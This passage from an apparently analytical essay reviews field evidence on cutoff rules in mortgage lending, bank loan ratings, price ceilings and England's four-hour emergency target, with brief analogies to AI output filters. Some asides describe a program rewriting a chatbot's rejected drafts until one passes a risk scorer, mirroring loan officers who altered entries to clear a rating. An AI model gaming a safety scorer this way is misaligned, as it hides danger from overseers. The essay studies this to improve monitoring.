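The data do show one other way to get under the limit, which is to switch to an adjustable-rate mortgage. These usually start with a lower interest rate than fixed-rate mortgages, and in early 2014 the rate that lenders had to use in the ratio was about one percentage point lower. A fall from 4.3% to 3.3% cuts the monthly payment on a 30-year loan by about 11%. If the mortgage is the borrower's only debt, that lowers a ratio of 45% to 40% with no change in the amount borrowed. After the rule, adjustable-rate loans became more common among jumbo loans just under 43%, but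 not among exempt loans. This is a clear case of substitution, because a borrower who switches meets the limit but takes on the risk that payments will rise later.

Switching to adjustable-rate loans was probably uncommon, though. DeFusco and colleagues calculate that at most 12% of the fixed-rate loans that seemed to have disappeared had become adjustable-rate loans. With both kinds of loan in the sample, about a third of the loans that would have exceeded the 43% limit moved below it, and 10% disappeared. They also found little sign that borrowers had escaped the rule by shrinking jumbo loans until Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy them.

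The study can't show whether the rule changed ordinary jumbo loans. It assumes the rule did not affect the number of loans with ratios of 38% or less, and its interest-rate comparison detects only changes on one side of the limit relative to the other. If lenders had raised rates on all jumbo loans to pay for extra compliance staff, neither method would have detected it.

### What happened to defaults

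Reducing the number of high-ratio loans prevents defaults only if those loans are more likely to default or if the borrowers would not have got into trouble without them. DeFusco and colleagues asked what the rule would have done in the last housing crisis, rather than tracking defaults on loans made in 2014. They used loans from 2005 to 2008 and counted a default if, within five years, the borrower fell more than 90 days behind or the lender repossessed the home.

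Jumbo loans with ratios above 43% did not consistently default more often than those just below it, so the rule as it stood in 2014 would have made little difference to the default rate. Across all mortgages, loans with higher ratios did default more often. If the rule had covered the whole market and changed the same share of loans as it did among jumbo loans, it would have lowered the five-year default rate by about 0.2 percentage points for loans from 2007 and 2008, and by less for earlier ones. By comparison, as many as 24% of the 2007 loans defaulted. The published paper concludes that the rule would have reduced defaults only slightly.

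The effect is small partly because few loans changed. The rule moved 2.7% of jumbo loans below the limit and eliminated another 2%. Even if each loan that moved had become 5 percentage points less likely to default, the overall default rate would have fallen by only 0.14 points.

The estimate also tends to overstate the limit's benefit, because it assumes that a loan that moves below 43% becomes as safe as the loans already there. That is reasonable for a borrower who borrowed less, but not for one who switched to an adjustable rate or emptied a savings account. But the simulation leaves out any wider benefits. DeFusco and colleagues suggest that limits on the ratio may do more good by restraining house prices or helping households keep up their spending in a downturn.

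A change in the opposite direction provides actual repayment records. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures mortgages for borrowers who might otherwise struggle to get them, was exempt from the 43% limit but had its own rule at the same ratio. From April 2013, a human underwriter had to review any application with a credit score below 620 and a ratio above 43%. In August 2016 the agency dropped this requirement and let its automated scoring system approve such loans. Under the old rule, an underwriter could still approve them, much as a human reviewer may still release drafts that a chatbot system has sent for review because of their high risk scores.

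*Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024) studied loans from the year before and the year after the change, using borrowers with scores above 620 as the comparison group. Loans above 43% had made up 8% to 9% of lending to low-score borrowers. Their share reached 23% within two months of the change and nearly 37% after five. Under the old rule, loans had clustered at 43% and dropped off at 44%. This pattern almost vanished after the change, which is strong evidence that the review requirement had caused it.

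Total lending to low-score borrowers rose about 10.3% above its estimated level without the change. Loans equal to another 8.6% of that level moved from just below 43% to above it. So a little over half of the additional loans above the line were new, and the old rule had held the rest below it.

However, some borrowers below the line may not have reduced their borrowing. Gao and colleagues point out that borrowers have some discretion over whether to report income such as a bonus, and that they had more reason to report it before 2016. This extra income could inflate the 8.6% but probably not the 10.3%.

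Delinquency rates did not rise significantly, either above or below 43%. The main measure was whether a borrower fell 90 days behind within two years, which happened to about 14% of low-score borrowers with high ratios. The result was the same over three and four years, and in the counties where unemployment rose most.

A stable delinquency rate still means more delinquent loans if lenders make more loans. Suppose the new loans became delinquent at the 14% rate typical of this group. Then for every 100 loans the review requirement had stopped, it had prevented 14 delinquencies and blocked 86 loans that would not have become delinquent. Under that assumption, the requirement reduced delinquencies only by reducing lending, since it was no better than chance at picking out the loans within the group that would become delinquent.

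The change also removed the special treatment of ratios above 43% and, at the same time, replaced a human decision with an automated one. If the algorithm is better at spotting bad risks, as Gao and colleagues think possible, it may have offset some of the extra danger from higher ratios. Their result therefore doesn't show that removing a limit alone would be harmless.

The additional lending went mainly to White and higher-income borrowers. Lending rose by about 10% among White borrowers and 1% among Black borrowers, and by about 12% among higher-income borrowers and 3% among lower-income borrowers. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm had less historical data on Black and low-income applicants. In their economic model, lenders' supply of credit accounts for only a third to a half of these gaps, and differences in demand account for the rest.

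Fear of blame seems to have mattered here, as it did in the jumbo market. Banks increased their lending to low-score borrowers by 16.1%, compared with about 11% for other lenders, which tend to worry less about regulators. This fits the idea that banks had refused acceptable loans because they feared the FHA would question a human underwriter's decision. Such refusals had harmed borrowers, since those who could get a mortgage because of the change moved to school districts rated one to two points higher on a ten-point scale.

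### The cutoff that lenders use now

The 43% line now has little effect on the market as a whole. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) covers more than 30 million applications for home-purchase mortgages from 2018 to 2024. Lenders denied roughly 8% to 10% of applications across debt-to-income ratios from 20% to 50%. At 43%, the denial rate rose by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, and applications did not cluster below the line. At 50%, the rate jumped by 15 to 17 points. Lenders denied more than 80% of applications with ratios above 60%.

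This is consistent with the earlier findings on jumbo loans, which are a small part of the market. Nearly all other loans were exempt from the 43% limit from the start, so a study of the whole market would be expected to find little bunching. The records also give some ratios near 43% only as bands, such as 40% to 43%, which could hide a small cluster of applications just under the limit.

The jump at 50% shows where lenders now set the cutoff, but not how many loans it prevents. An applicant turned down by one lender may get the loan from another, and the records don't link applications across lenders. Other applicants may ask for a smaller loan because they expect a refusal. The records also lack credit scores and later repayments, so they can't show whether an applicant at 51% is much more likely to default than one at 49%.

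A fixed cutoff can also become stricter without being changed. Garcia and Garriga give the example of a household with a monthly income of $6,000 and $500 in other debt payments that wants to borrow $400,000. At an interest rate of 3%, its debt-to-income ratio is 36.4%, well within the limit. At 7%, the ratio is 52.7%, and many lenders would refuse. As interest rates rose, the overall denial rate went from 12.2% in 2021 to 15.7% in 2023. The refusals may be justified, since the higher payments are a real burden. But comparing the number of loans above a cutoff in two different years mixes the effect of the cutoff with that of interest rates, so the jumbo study used exempt loans to adjust its baseline.

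### Meeting a limit with savings

Regulators also limit the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan relative to the value of the home. This limit addresses a different danger, that house prices fall and the borrower owes more than the home is worth. To meet it, a buyer needs a cheaper home or a larger down payment, which often comes out of savings. Reporting more income doesn't help.

Suppose a family has $60,000 in savings and wants to buy a $400,000 home. If mortgages are limited to 90% of the home's value, they must pay $40,000 themselves and can keep $20,000. If the limit is 85%, they must pay all $60,000. Their loan falls from $360,000 to $340,000, so they are less likely to owe more than the home is worth, but they have nothing left for a broken boiler or a month without pay.

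Norway introduced limits at these two levels. *The Negative Liquidity Effect of Mortgage Regulation*, by Aastveit, Juelsrud and Getz Wold, found this pattern in data on household finances, home purchases and spending. The limits reduced debt relative to home values, but also reduced the savings households could draw on quickly. That loss persisted and was larger for first-time buyers. Average spending did not change, but buyers subject to the limits cut spending more when they lost income.

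Earlier versions of the study give more detail on the other responses. *Mortgage regulation and financial vulnerability at the household level* (2020) reports that the limits reduced lending substantially, especially by preventing some loans entirely. According to *The leverage-liquidity trade-off of mortgage regulation* (2022), households became less likely to buy a home and had less debt and lower interest costs. Households that had less in savings because of the limit cut their spending more when they became unemployed. The Norwegian limits therefore prevented some purchases and made some loans smaller, but part of the remaining risk shifted from high mortgage debt to low savings.

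Whether this counts as a success depends on which harm the limit was meant to prevent. A lender is safer if the loan is smaller relative to the home. *Does mortgage regulation stabilize household consumption?* (2024) concludes that such limits are unlikely to steady household spending, at least through their effect on household finances. The spending of buyers subject to the limit reacted more strongly to a loss of income and no differently to a loss of wealth, so their smaller debt brought no offsetting benefit when they lost wealth.

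Van Bekkum, Gabarro and colleagues found a more favourable result in the Netherlands. Loans bunched at the limit and buyers used up cash to meet it, but households had less financial distress afterwards. The benefit of smaller debts seems to have outweighed the loss of savings. The level of the limit may partly explain this. It was 106%, according to *The impact of mortgage regulation on homeownership and household leverage*, a Finnish study that reviews both countries. A Dutch buyer could therefore still borrow more than the home was worth and needed little cash to comply, while a Norwegian buyer under the stricter limit had to find 15% of the price.

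## Field evidence from credit-score cutoffs and price ceilings

Mortgage data record a borrower's final debt ratio, but not the steps that brought it under the limit. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost 250,000 consumer loan applications at a large European bank whose records do show such steps. The bank's computer rated each applicant and rejected anyone whose rating missed a cutoff. Loan officers could not overrule it or add their own impressions of the customer, but they entered the data behind the rating, and the bank rewarded them for lending more.

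### Trying again until the rating passes

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013), an earlier version of the study, describes the rating system. Ratings ran from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and combined an outside credit score with personal details, the customer's history at the bank, and income, expenses, assets and debts. The bank accepted ratings of 14 or better until the end of 2008, and only 11 or better from January 2009. An officer whose applicant failed could change an entry and ask for a new rating. Officers requested 442,255 ratings for 242,011 applications, or 1.83 per application.

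Loan officers had good reason to try an application again. A bonus of up to 25% of salary depended on the volume and terms of their loans, and later defaults did not reduce it. Getting an application accepted was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving an accepted applicant's rating by one notch. The bank checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, so a false entry carried some risk. Its official records kept only the last attempt for each application, but one risk-management system stored every attempt, which officers generally didn't know.

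In one case from May 2009, a customer with a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000 asked to borrow €4,000. The rating was 12, one notch short of approval. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a rating of 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

To test whether the cutoff caused such behaviour in general, Berg and colleagues compared the number of attempts on either side of it. Under the stricter rule, applications first rated 11 averaged 1.93 attempts, and those first rated 12 averaged 2.76. Under the old rule, the jump came between 14, with 2.09 attempts, and 15, with 3.23. The jump moved when the bank moved the cutoff, which suggests that it didn't occur only because riskier customers have more complicated finances.

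Applications that started at 15 or worse received fewer attempts after the rule became stricter, because the change put them further from passing. This fits the prediction of strategic classification that people give up on cases too far from the cutoff. The number of attempts hardly changed for ordinary applications, which started between 1 and 11.

Loans that took many attempts defaulted within a year at a different rate from other loans with the same final rating. If officers had simply been correcting mistakes, which would make the final rating more accurate, the two rates should have been about the same.

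| Loans | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, all ratings | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| 2008, rating 14 (the cutoff) | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| From 2009, all ratings | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| From 2009, rating 11 (the cutoff) | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The gap two notches better than the cutoff, where officers had no need to change anything, was about half a percentage point in 2008 and close to zero afterwards. Other details also point to manipulation. The first rating predicted default, while the improvement between the first and last attempts added no useful information. Defaults were more common when the attempts followed each other quickly. They were also more common when officers had lowered a customer's recorded debts or costs. Officers could do this by leaving something out, whereas adding income required a document.

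This is relocation in the strict sense, because the rating improved while the danger remained. It is less clear how much danger the stricter cutoff removed. It ended lending at ratings 12 to 14, and loans rated 14 had a default rate of at least 7%. But the loans that reached 11 after more than two attempts defaulted at 10.11%, a higher rate than loans rated 14 after one or two attempts the year before. The comparison is rough because economic conditions had changed, but it suggests that some borrowers whom the new cutoff should have excluded got loans with better ratings.

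In the published version, Berg and colleagues report that manipulation was widespread among officers and that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points, and conclude that banks must either correct the incentives or reliably detect false entries. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) support the emphasis on pay in *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, which examines another lender's switch from fixed salaries to pay based on volume. The new scheme raised the rate at which officers made loans by 31%, loan size by 15% and the default rate by 28%.

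A program that rewrites a chatbot's rejected drafts until one passes is in much the same position as these officers. An operator who kept every draft could run the same test, using a held-out scorer to check whether replies that passed on the fifth attempt are more dangerous than equally scored replies that passed on the first.

### A cutoff that triggers a second look

A cutoff can also send a case to another person instead of refusing it. Tobias Berg studied such a rule in *Playing the devil's advocate* (2014), using 76,372 mortgage applications to a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank sorted applications by a rating from 1 to 12 and by the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Loan officers could approve the safer ones on their own. Riskier ones went to a risk manager, who studied the documents, questioned the officer by phone or email, and made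 the final decision. The bank refused outright only the applications rated 9 or worse, less than 1% of the total.

Loan officers earned more by lending more, while risk managers received a fixed salary and the bank held them responsible if too many loans went bad. In one of Berg's examples, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work, but the application included no money for repairs and their income could not have covered any. The risk manager rejected the application.

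Before May 2009, risk managers had to review only loans for more than the value of the home. The bank then extended the requirement to several other groups, including applicants rated 6 to 8 who wanted to borrow between 90% and 100% of the home's value. Among loans of that size after the change, 4.36% of those rated 5, which nobody reviewed, defaulted within two years, compared with 2.54% of those rated 6, which risk managers did review, even though 6 is a worse rating. Before the change, there was no such drop between 5 and 6.

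Berg's main estimate, which adjusts for how default rises with the rating, implies that review cut the odds of default by 66%, or about 2.8 percentage points for borrowers near the cutoff. A separate comparison of the newly covered groups with all other loans, before and after May 2009, gives a reduction of nearly 60%.

Officers could have avoided reviews by improving an application's figures, as they did in the consumer-loan study. If they did this mainly with their worst applications, the unreviewed loans would look worse and the reviews would seem more effective than they were. The bank's system kept the figures officers first entered, so Berg could classify each application by whether those figures would have required a review. With this classification, the estimated reduction fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Officers probably did avoid some reviews this way, but that explains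 little of the result.

The reviews also reduced lending. About 28% of the applications that needed review ended in a loan, compared with 43% of the others, although the two groups also differed in other ways. To see whether the refusals were worthwhile, suppose applications near the cutoff would have defaulted at a rate of 5% without review, and review cut this to 2.5% purely by refusing the riskiest. If risk managers refused one application in five, which matches the acceptance rate of about 80% that Berg reports, the refused applications would have defaulted at a rate of 15%. If they refused one in three, the rate would have been 10%. Either rate is several times that of the approved loans, which would mean the managers were good at choosing which applications to refuse.

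Delinquency rates did not rise significantly when the Federal Housing Administration dropped its human reviews, but an algorithm took over the decision. At the bank Berg studied, without a review the decision was left to an officer whose bonus depended on making the loan, and a second opinion is presumably more useful when the first is biased. Berg found about the same effect for experienced and inexperienced officers, which makes it less likely that the reviews helped simply because managers were better trained.

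This is the clearest evidence from lending that a threshold rule can reduce harm. The reduction came from a person who had more information and no stake in approval. An AI developer who sends high-scoring outputs to a second model is unlikely to get the same benefit if that model shares the first one's errors.

### The dispute over a score of 620

Researchers can dispute why defaults jump at a cutoff even when the jump is real. The best-known example concerns the FICO score, the most widely used measure of a borrower's credit history in the United States. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means lower risk. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, mortgage lenders treated 620 as an important dividing line.

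Many lenders sold their mortgages soon after making them. Other firms bundled the loans and sold shares in the bundles to investors, a process called securitisation. A lender who expects to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used the 620 cutoff to test whether lenders had become careless.

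A 2008 draft of the paper describes more than a million subprime loans for home purchases made between 2001 and 2006. Keys and colleagues focused on loans whose borrowers had provided little or no proof of income. On average, there were about twice as many of these just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 were more likely to default within two years, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points against an average default rate of 5%, even though the borrowers' higher scores should have made them slightly safer.

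They argued that investors preferred loans with scores of 620 or more. A lender could sell such a loan more easily, and so put less effort into finding out things the buyer would never see, such as how secure the borrower's job was. Loans with full proof of income supported this account. Their cutoff was 600, where the number of loans also doubled, but defaults did not jump. The borrower's finances were already documented, so a careful lender had less to discover.

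Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, proposed a different cause. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to carry out a basic review of borrowers with scores above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance. Both companies built the cutoffs into software that lenders also used for loans they meant to keep or sell elsewhere. They argued that lenders checked borrowers below 620 more carefully because the lenders' own procedures required it, whether or not they could sell the loan.

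Bubb and Kaufman show that such a rule can be sensible even if risk changes smoothly with the score. Suppose a detailed check costs 2% of the loan and identifies half of the borrowers who would default, and a default loses the whole amount. At a score where 4% of borrowers would default, the check saves 2% of the loan on average, exactly what it costs. The lender should therefore check everyone below that score and nobody above it. About 2% of the loans made just below the score then go bad, compared with 4% just above it, even though the borrowers are nearly identical and the lender keeps every loan.

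However, the simple model does not explain the number of loans. In this example, checks eliminate only 2 of every 100 loans just below the line, but the data show about half as many loans there as just above it. Real checks presumably also turn away or discourage many people who would have repaid.

The two explanations differ on whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans above 620. Keys and colleagues could not test this with their main dataset, which contained only sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included loans lenders had kept. They found jumps in the number of loans and in defaults at both 620 and 660, but no corresponding jump in the share sold.

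Keys and colleagues replied that this result mixed two markets. They argued that only private investors used the 620 rule and that loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hid its effect. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, so the markets were not separate. The jumps also continued in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down.

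Keys and colleagues also disagreed with Bubb and Kaufman about a natural experiment. For a time, New Jersey and Georgia had laws against predatory lending that made loans harder to sell. Keys and colleagues found that the jumps at a credit score of 620 shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and quickly returned afterward. Bubb and Kaufman objected that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

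Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data on both sold and retained loans and again concluded that securitisation had affected screening of subprime loans with little documentation. They pointed to how long loans took to sell as well as the share sold. A lender who sells a loan within a month carries its risk for less time than one who takes six months. But Bubb and Kaufman argue that looking only at poorly documented loans biases the comparison, because deciding how much proof to ask for is part of screening.

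Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case on the general claim, since a jump in defaults without a jump in loan sales is hard to attribute to those sales. The narrower claim about poorly documented subprime loans is still plausible. Both sides accept that lenders checked borrowers less carefully above 620 and that this made the loans just above the cutoff worse.

The dispute shows that a jump at a cutoff reflects everything that changes there. At 620, scrutiny changed, and the ease of selling the loan may have changed too. At the consumer-loan bank, officers altered the applications. In both cases, unusually many loans fell on the permitted side of the cutoff, and those loans defaulted more often than expected. But a borrower usually needs three to six months to improve a FICO score, and Keys and colleagues found little sign that borrowers had done so. The imbalance at 620 seems to come mostly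 from lenders declining to make loans below the cutoff, with few loans moving from below it to above it. A count of outputs around a chatbot's cutoff could mislead in the same way if, for instance, outputs above a certain score also go to a stricter model.

### When a ceiling becomes a target

The remaining danger is that a limit pulls up cases that were well below it. Price ceilings provide a test. Sellers who want to charge more, but fear that competitors will undercut them, need a price they can all settle on without an agreement. A legal maximum is an obvious candidate, and economists call such a number a focal point.

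When a bank charges exactly the maximum price, the ceiling may have either lowered its price or raised it. Suppose that, without a ceiling, one bank would charge 15% interest on its credit cards and another would charge 20%. If the law sets a ceiling of 18% and both charge 18%, the ceiling has raised the first bank's rate and lowered the second's. Because the final rates are identical, researchers can separate the two effects only by estimating what each bank would have charged without the ceiling.

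Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, made such an estimate for American credit cards in the 1980s, when many states limited interest rates. Their model distinguishes banks that would have charged more without the ceiling from banks that would have charged less but matched it. They concluded that the second pattern was common in the early 1980s and had weakened by the end of the decade, as banks began to compete nationally.

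DeYoung and Phillips (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *Payday Loan Pricing*, a study of about 35,000 payday loans made in Colorado between 2000 and 2006. Early in the period, lenders set prices much as they would in a competitive market, but over time prices rose towards the state's legal maximum. The authors regard this as consistent with lenders using the maximum as a focal point.

But a gradual rise may have other explanations. Lenders' costs may have gone up, their customers may have become riskier, or lenders may have learned that borrowers who urgently need cash rarely compare prices. Any of these could have raised prices without a ceiling, in which case the ceiling stopped a rise it didn't cause. The credit-card study addresses this problem more directly, but its answer depends on how well its model predicts prices without a ceiling.

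These studies concern typical behaviour, which the other lending evidence hardly covers. The mechanism works only if someone gains from moving closer to the limit and had been holding back for another reason. That doesn't describe a fixed chatbot behind a filter, but it might describe a company that had kept its product well away from dangerous subjects, if its competitors were already answering more questions and it took a published safety cutoff to mean that everything below the cutoff was acceptable.

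### Showing reviewers less of the score

Cutoffs also affect people who use risk scores to make decisions. Someone reviewing a loan or a flagged chatbot reply may see the exact score, or only whether it exceeds a cutoff. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested which works better in an experiment with 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years' experience.

Each specialist judged real applications for past loans and earned 10 cents for approving a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or denying one that the borrower had not. After ten practice cases, they decided 50 more in five blocks of ten. In one block they saw only the application. In another they also saw an AI model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance of repayment. In the other three, instead of the estimate, they saw only whether it was above 30, 50 or 70. The order of the blocks was random.

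| Information shown with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| Full AI score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score is above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score is above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score is above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving every application would have been correct 66% of the time, so unaided specialists did only slightly better. The full score helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant. A simple yes or no with a cutoff at 50 raised accuracy by a further 4 percentage points. Specialists also took 42.6 seconds per application with it, about 3 seconds less than with the full score.

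The specialists decided better with less information, apparently because they gave too much weight to their own impressions. A specialist who dislikes an application can dismiss a score of 55 as barely positive. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50, the same application looks no different from one that scored 95, and the specialist is more likely to approve it. Approval rates fit this explanation. A "yes" led to more approvals when the cutoff was higher, so the specialists understood that it was then a stronger recommendation.

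The position of the cutoff mattered more than the simplicity of the message, since cutoffs of 30 and 70 were no better than the full score. Many specialists still said they would prefer a cutoff above 50. When given a choice of assistance, 69 of the 149 chose the full score, 45 chose a yes or no, and 35 chose no AI.

Even the best arrangement fell well short of the 82% that specialists would have achieved by always following the AI. The model had already taken into account everything useful in the applications, so departing from its advice was, on average, a mistake. Hiding the exact score could do more harm where reviewers know something the model does not. Dreyfuss and Hoong also mention a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which people checking facts did no better with a coarser score than with the full one.

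Nobody in the experiment could alter an application to turn a "no" into a "yes", so the experiment offers no evidence on whether caps move danger below the cutoff. The best cutoff also depended on the payments. Wrong approvals and wrong denials cost the specialist the same amount, which makes 50 the natural cutoff. If a bad loan cost nine times as much as a good one earned, a lender should approve only applicants with at least a 90% chance of repaying. For reviewers of dangerous AI outputs, the harms from the two kinds of error are at least as unequal, so a yes or no at 50 would lead them to release far too much.

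## Field evidence from hospital waiting targets and social media rules

In the lending studies, loans just inside a cutoff were often riskier than their scores implied. In England's emergency departments, a time limit produced an obvious pile-up just below the cutoff but still seems to have saved lives. A government target gives hospitals four hours from a patient's arrival to admit, discharge or transfer them. Hospitals had to do this for 98% of patients when the target took full effect in 2004, and for 95% from 2010.

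Hospitals were under strong pressure to comply. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the 95% target in a given week paid about $300 for every patient who had stayed longer than four hours, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. Many departments installed software that tracked each patient's time and alerted doctors as the limit approached.

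Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated how this affected waits, treatment and deaths. The study provides good evidence on bunching and harm among the patients affected, but less on ordinary short visits and the very longest waits.

### Patients who leave just before four hours

A 2019 draft by Gruber and colleagues covers 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving rose sharply in the last few minutes before the four-hour target and dropped immediately afterwards. Records from a large hospital in California, where the target did not apply, had no such spike.

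The target covered every public hospital in England, and no systematic records of waits exist from before it began, so the researchers had to estimate how waits would have been distributed without it from the parts of the data that it seemed not to have affected. They counted patients in ten-minute bins, fitted a smooth curve to the bins outside the range of 180 to 400 minutes, and extended the curve across that gap. They chose the lower edge of the gap by eye, where the observed numbers start to change sharply, and moved the upper edge until the surplus of patients before four hours equalled the shortfall after it.

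By this estimate, patients whose departures moved from after the limit to before it left 59 minutes earlier on average. The average was 21 minutes for everyone in the 180-to-400-minute window and 7 minutes for all patients.

The comparison hospital has the same staff and software but no special reason to care about the four-hour mark. The estimates therefore exclude any benefit from the doctors and computer systems that hospitals added because of the target.

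The method also assumes that the target did not affect visits shorter than three hours. Gruber and colleagues checked this by looking at new arrivals when many patients in the department were close to the limit. New arrivals who could expect to stay three to four hours waited noticeably longer, but those who could expect to leave within three hours did not. Doctors seem to have made time for patients about to breach the limit by delaying others with similarly long visits, not those with short ones. However, this test detects only temporary shifts. If departments had permanently changed how they handled minor cases, the fitted curve would have included the change in its baseline.

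Some routine work probably changed. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care; a review study* describes research in which trainee doctors lost practice at skills such as complex stitching because departments saved time by sending patients who needed such treatment to other specialists.

### What happened to the patients

Outcomes for patients who leave just before four hours are hard to interpret because some would have left by then anyway, while others would have stayed longer without the target. Patients with longer stays tend to be sicker, so getting them out earlier raises the death rate among patients who leave in the hour before the limit, even if the target harms nobody.

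Suppose 60 of every 100 patients in that hour would have been there without the target, with a death rate of 2.5%, and the other 40 would have stayed past the limit, with a death rate of 3.5%. The expected death rate for the mixture is 2.9%. A lower observed rate would suggest that the target had prevented deaths. Gruber and colleagues made this adjustment for each outcome, using the fitted curves to calculate the mixture's expected value.

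| Patients leaving between three and four hours | Expected from the mixture | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to a ward | 37.9% | +4.6 points |
| Sent home | 47.2% | −3.3 points |
| Referred elsewhere | 15.0% | −1.3 points |
| Tests per patient | 2.37 | +0.11 |
| Cost over 30 days | $2,607 | +$129 |
| Died within 30 days | 2.9% | −0.4 points |
| Died within a year | 9.0% | −0.3 points |

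Deaths within 30 days were about 14% below the expected rate. By the end of a year the reduction was only about 3%, and that estimate is much less certain. If the benefit lasts only a year and brings no later costs, the target cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, roughly the upper end of what British health authorities normally consider good value.

Gruber and colleagues think the fall in deaths came from shorter waits rather than from the additional admissions. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the more severe conditions had larger cuts in waiting time and larger falls in mortality, but no larger rise in admissions. The target led to fewer extra admissions on days when the wards were full than on other days, yet mortality fell by about as much. Deaths from strokes and lung disease fell, while deaths from cancer, where an hour makes little difference, did not change significantly. In a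 summary for VoxEU, they accept that such comparisons do not prove the cause.

*Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?* cites earlier studies that consistently found shorter waits under the target but had conflicting results on whether patients did better.

### Changing the care or changing the clock

Gruber and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that hospitals altered the recorded times without changing care. If staff record true times, each last digit should appear equally often, and the departures from this pattern implied that less than 1% of records were false. In 2011/12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, although a few false times would have spared them fines and bad publicity. Admissions, costs and deaths also changed at the four-hour mark, which would be odd if only the records had changed.

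The evidence from last digits is weaker than it sounds, because it can reveal a clerk who always writes 3 hours 59 minutes but not one who varies the invented times. The near misses show that falsification had limits, but some may still have occurred. The mortality result is the best evidence against falsification, because recording false times would not reduce deaths.

That answer depends on the patients who moved forward being about as ill as those who still left late. If hospitals had hurried or misrecorded mainly healthier patients, the death rate before four hours would look better than it should. Age and arrival by ambulance showed no sign of this, and the patients who moved had slightly worse medical histories, which would hide part of the benefit. But the characteristics the researchers used explained only about 6% of the variation in deaths, so the check could have missed differences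 in how ill people were on arrival.

Hospitals could also meet the target by sending patients elsewhere, and on this point the objection is partly right. The additional admissions did not lead to significantly more procedures or longer stays on the wards. Gruber and colleagues conclude that many were placeholders, in which moving the patient to a ward bed stopped the clock. The patients bunched before the four-hour mark therefore include some who got care sooner and some who mainly changed beds.

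New Zealand's experience suggests that the mix can change over time. In 2009 its government set a target for 95% of patients to spend no more than six hours in the emergency department. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, compared records from four hospitals with 68 interviews. If times were recorded accurately, about 10% of patients with a stay of 360 to 369 minutes should have stayed exactly 360. At one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011, which suggests that staff recorded some patients as leaving earlier than they did. Hospitals also moved patients about to exceed the limit into short-stay units next door. At another hospital in 2012, 24% of all emergency patients had a recorded stay of 15 minutes or less, largely because patients sent in by their family doctor went straight to such a unit.

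Tenbensel and colleagues found that gaming grew after the hospitals had made their real improvements, as more short-stay beds became available. They attribute the worst gaming to senior managers' strategies, and say it was possible because nobody independently checked the times. Evaluators could therefore find mostly better care in the first year of such a target and more manipulation at the same hospital three years later.

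They also mention that hospitals in England once commonly kept arriving patients in ambulances outside so that the clock started later. This is substitution, since the wait moves to a place the target doesn't measure. The English study measures time from entry into the department, so it would not count that delay.

### The longest waits

A target for the share of patients who leave within four hours works like a value-at-risk limit. The $300 fine was the same for a stay of four and a half hours as for one of twelve, so the rule itself gave hospitals no further reason to hurry once a patient had stayed past four hours, though doctors still had their own reasons. The study can't show how the target affected extremely long waits, because it assumes no effect on stays beyond 400 minutes.

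The target is still in use, although hospitals now fall well short of it. In early 2020, ministers seemed likely to scrap it. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute where two of the study's three authors worked, urged caution in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, had argued that the target overshadowed other measures that matter to patients, such as the time until treatment starts.

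In January 2026, hospitals dealt with 72.5% of patients within four hours, against an interim goal of 78% by March, according to The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show*. In the same month, 71,517 people waited more than twelve hours for a bed after a doctor had decided to admit them, the most since records began in 2010. NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* reports that the four-hour figure had risen to 77.1% by March. Both measures also get worse when hospitals are full, so these figures don't show that the target lengthened the worst waits. But the four-hour figure alone doesn't measure how many people waited more than twelve hours.

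### Posts that approach the line

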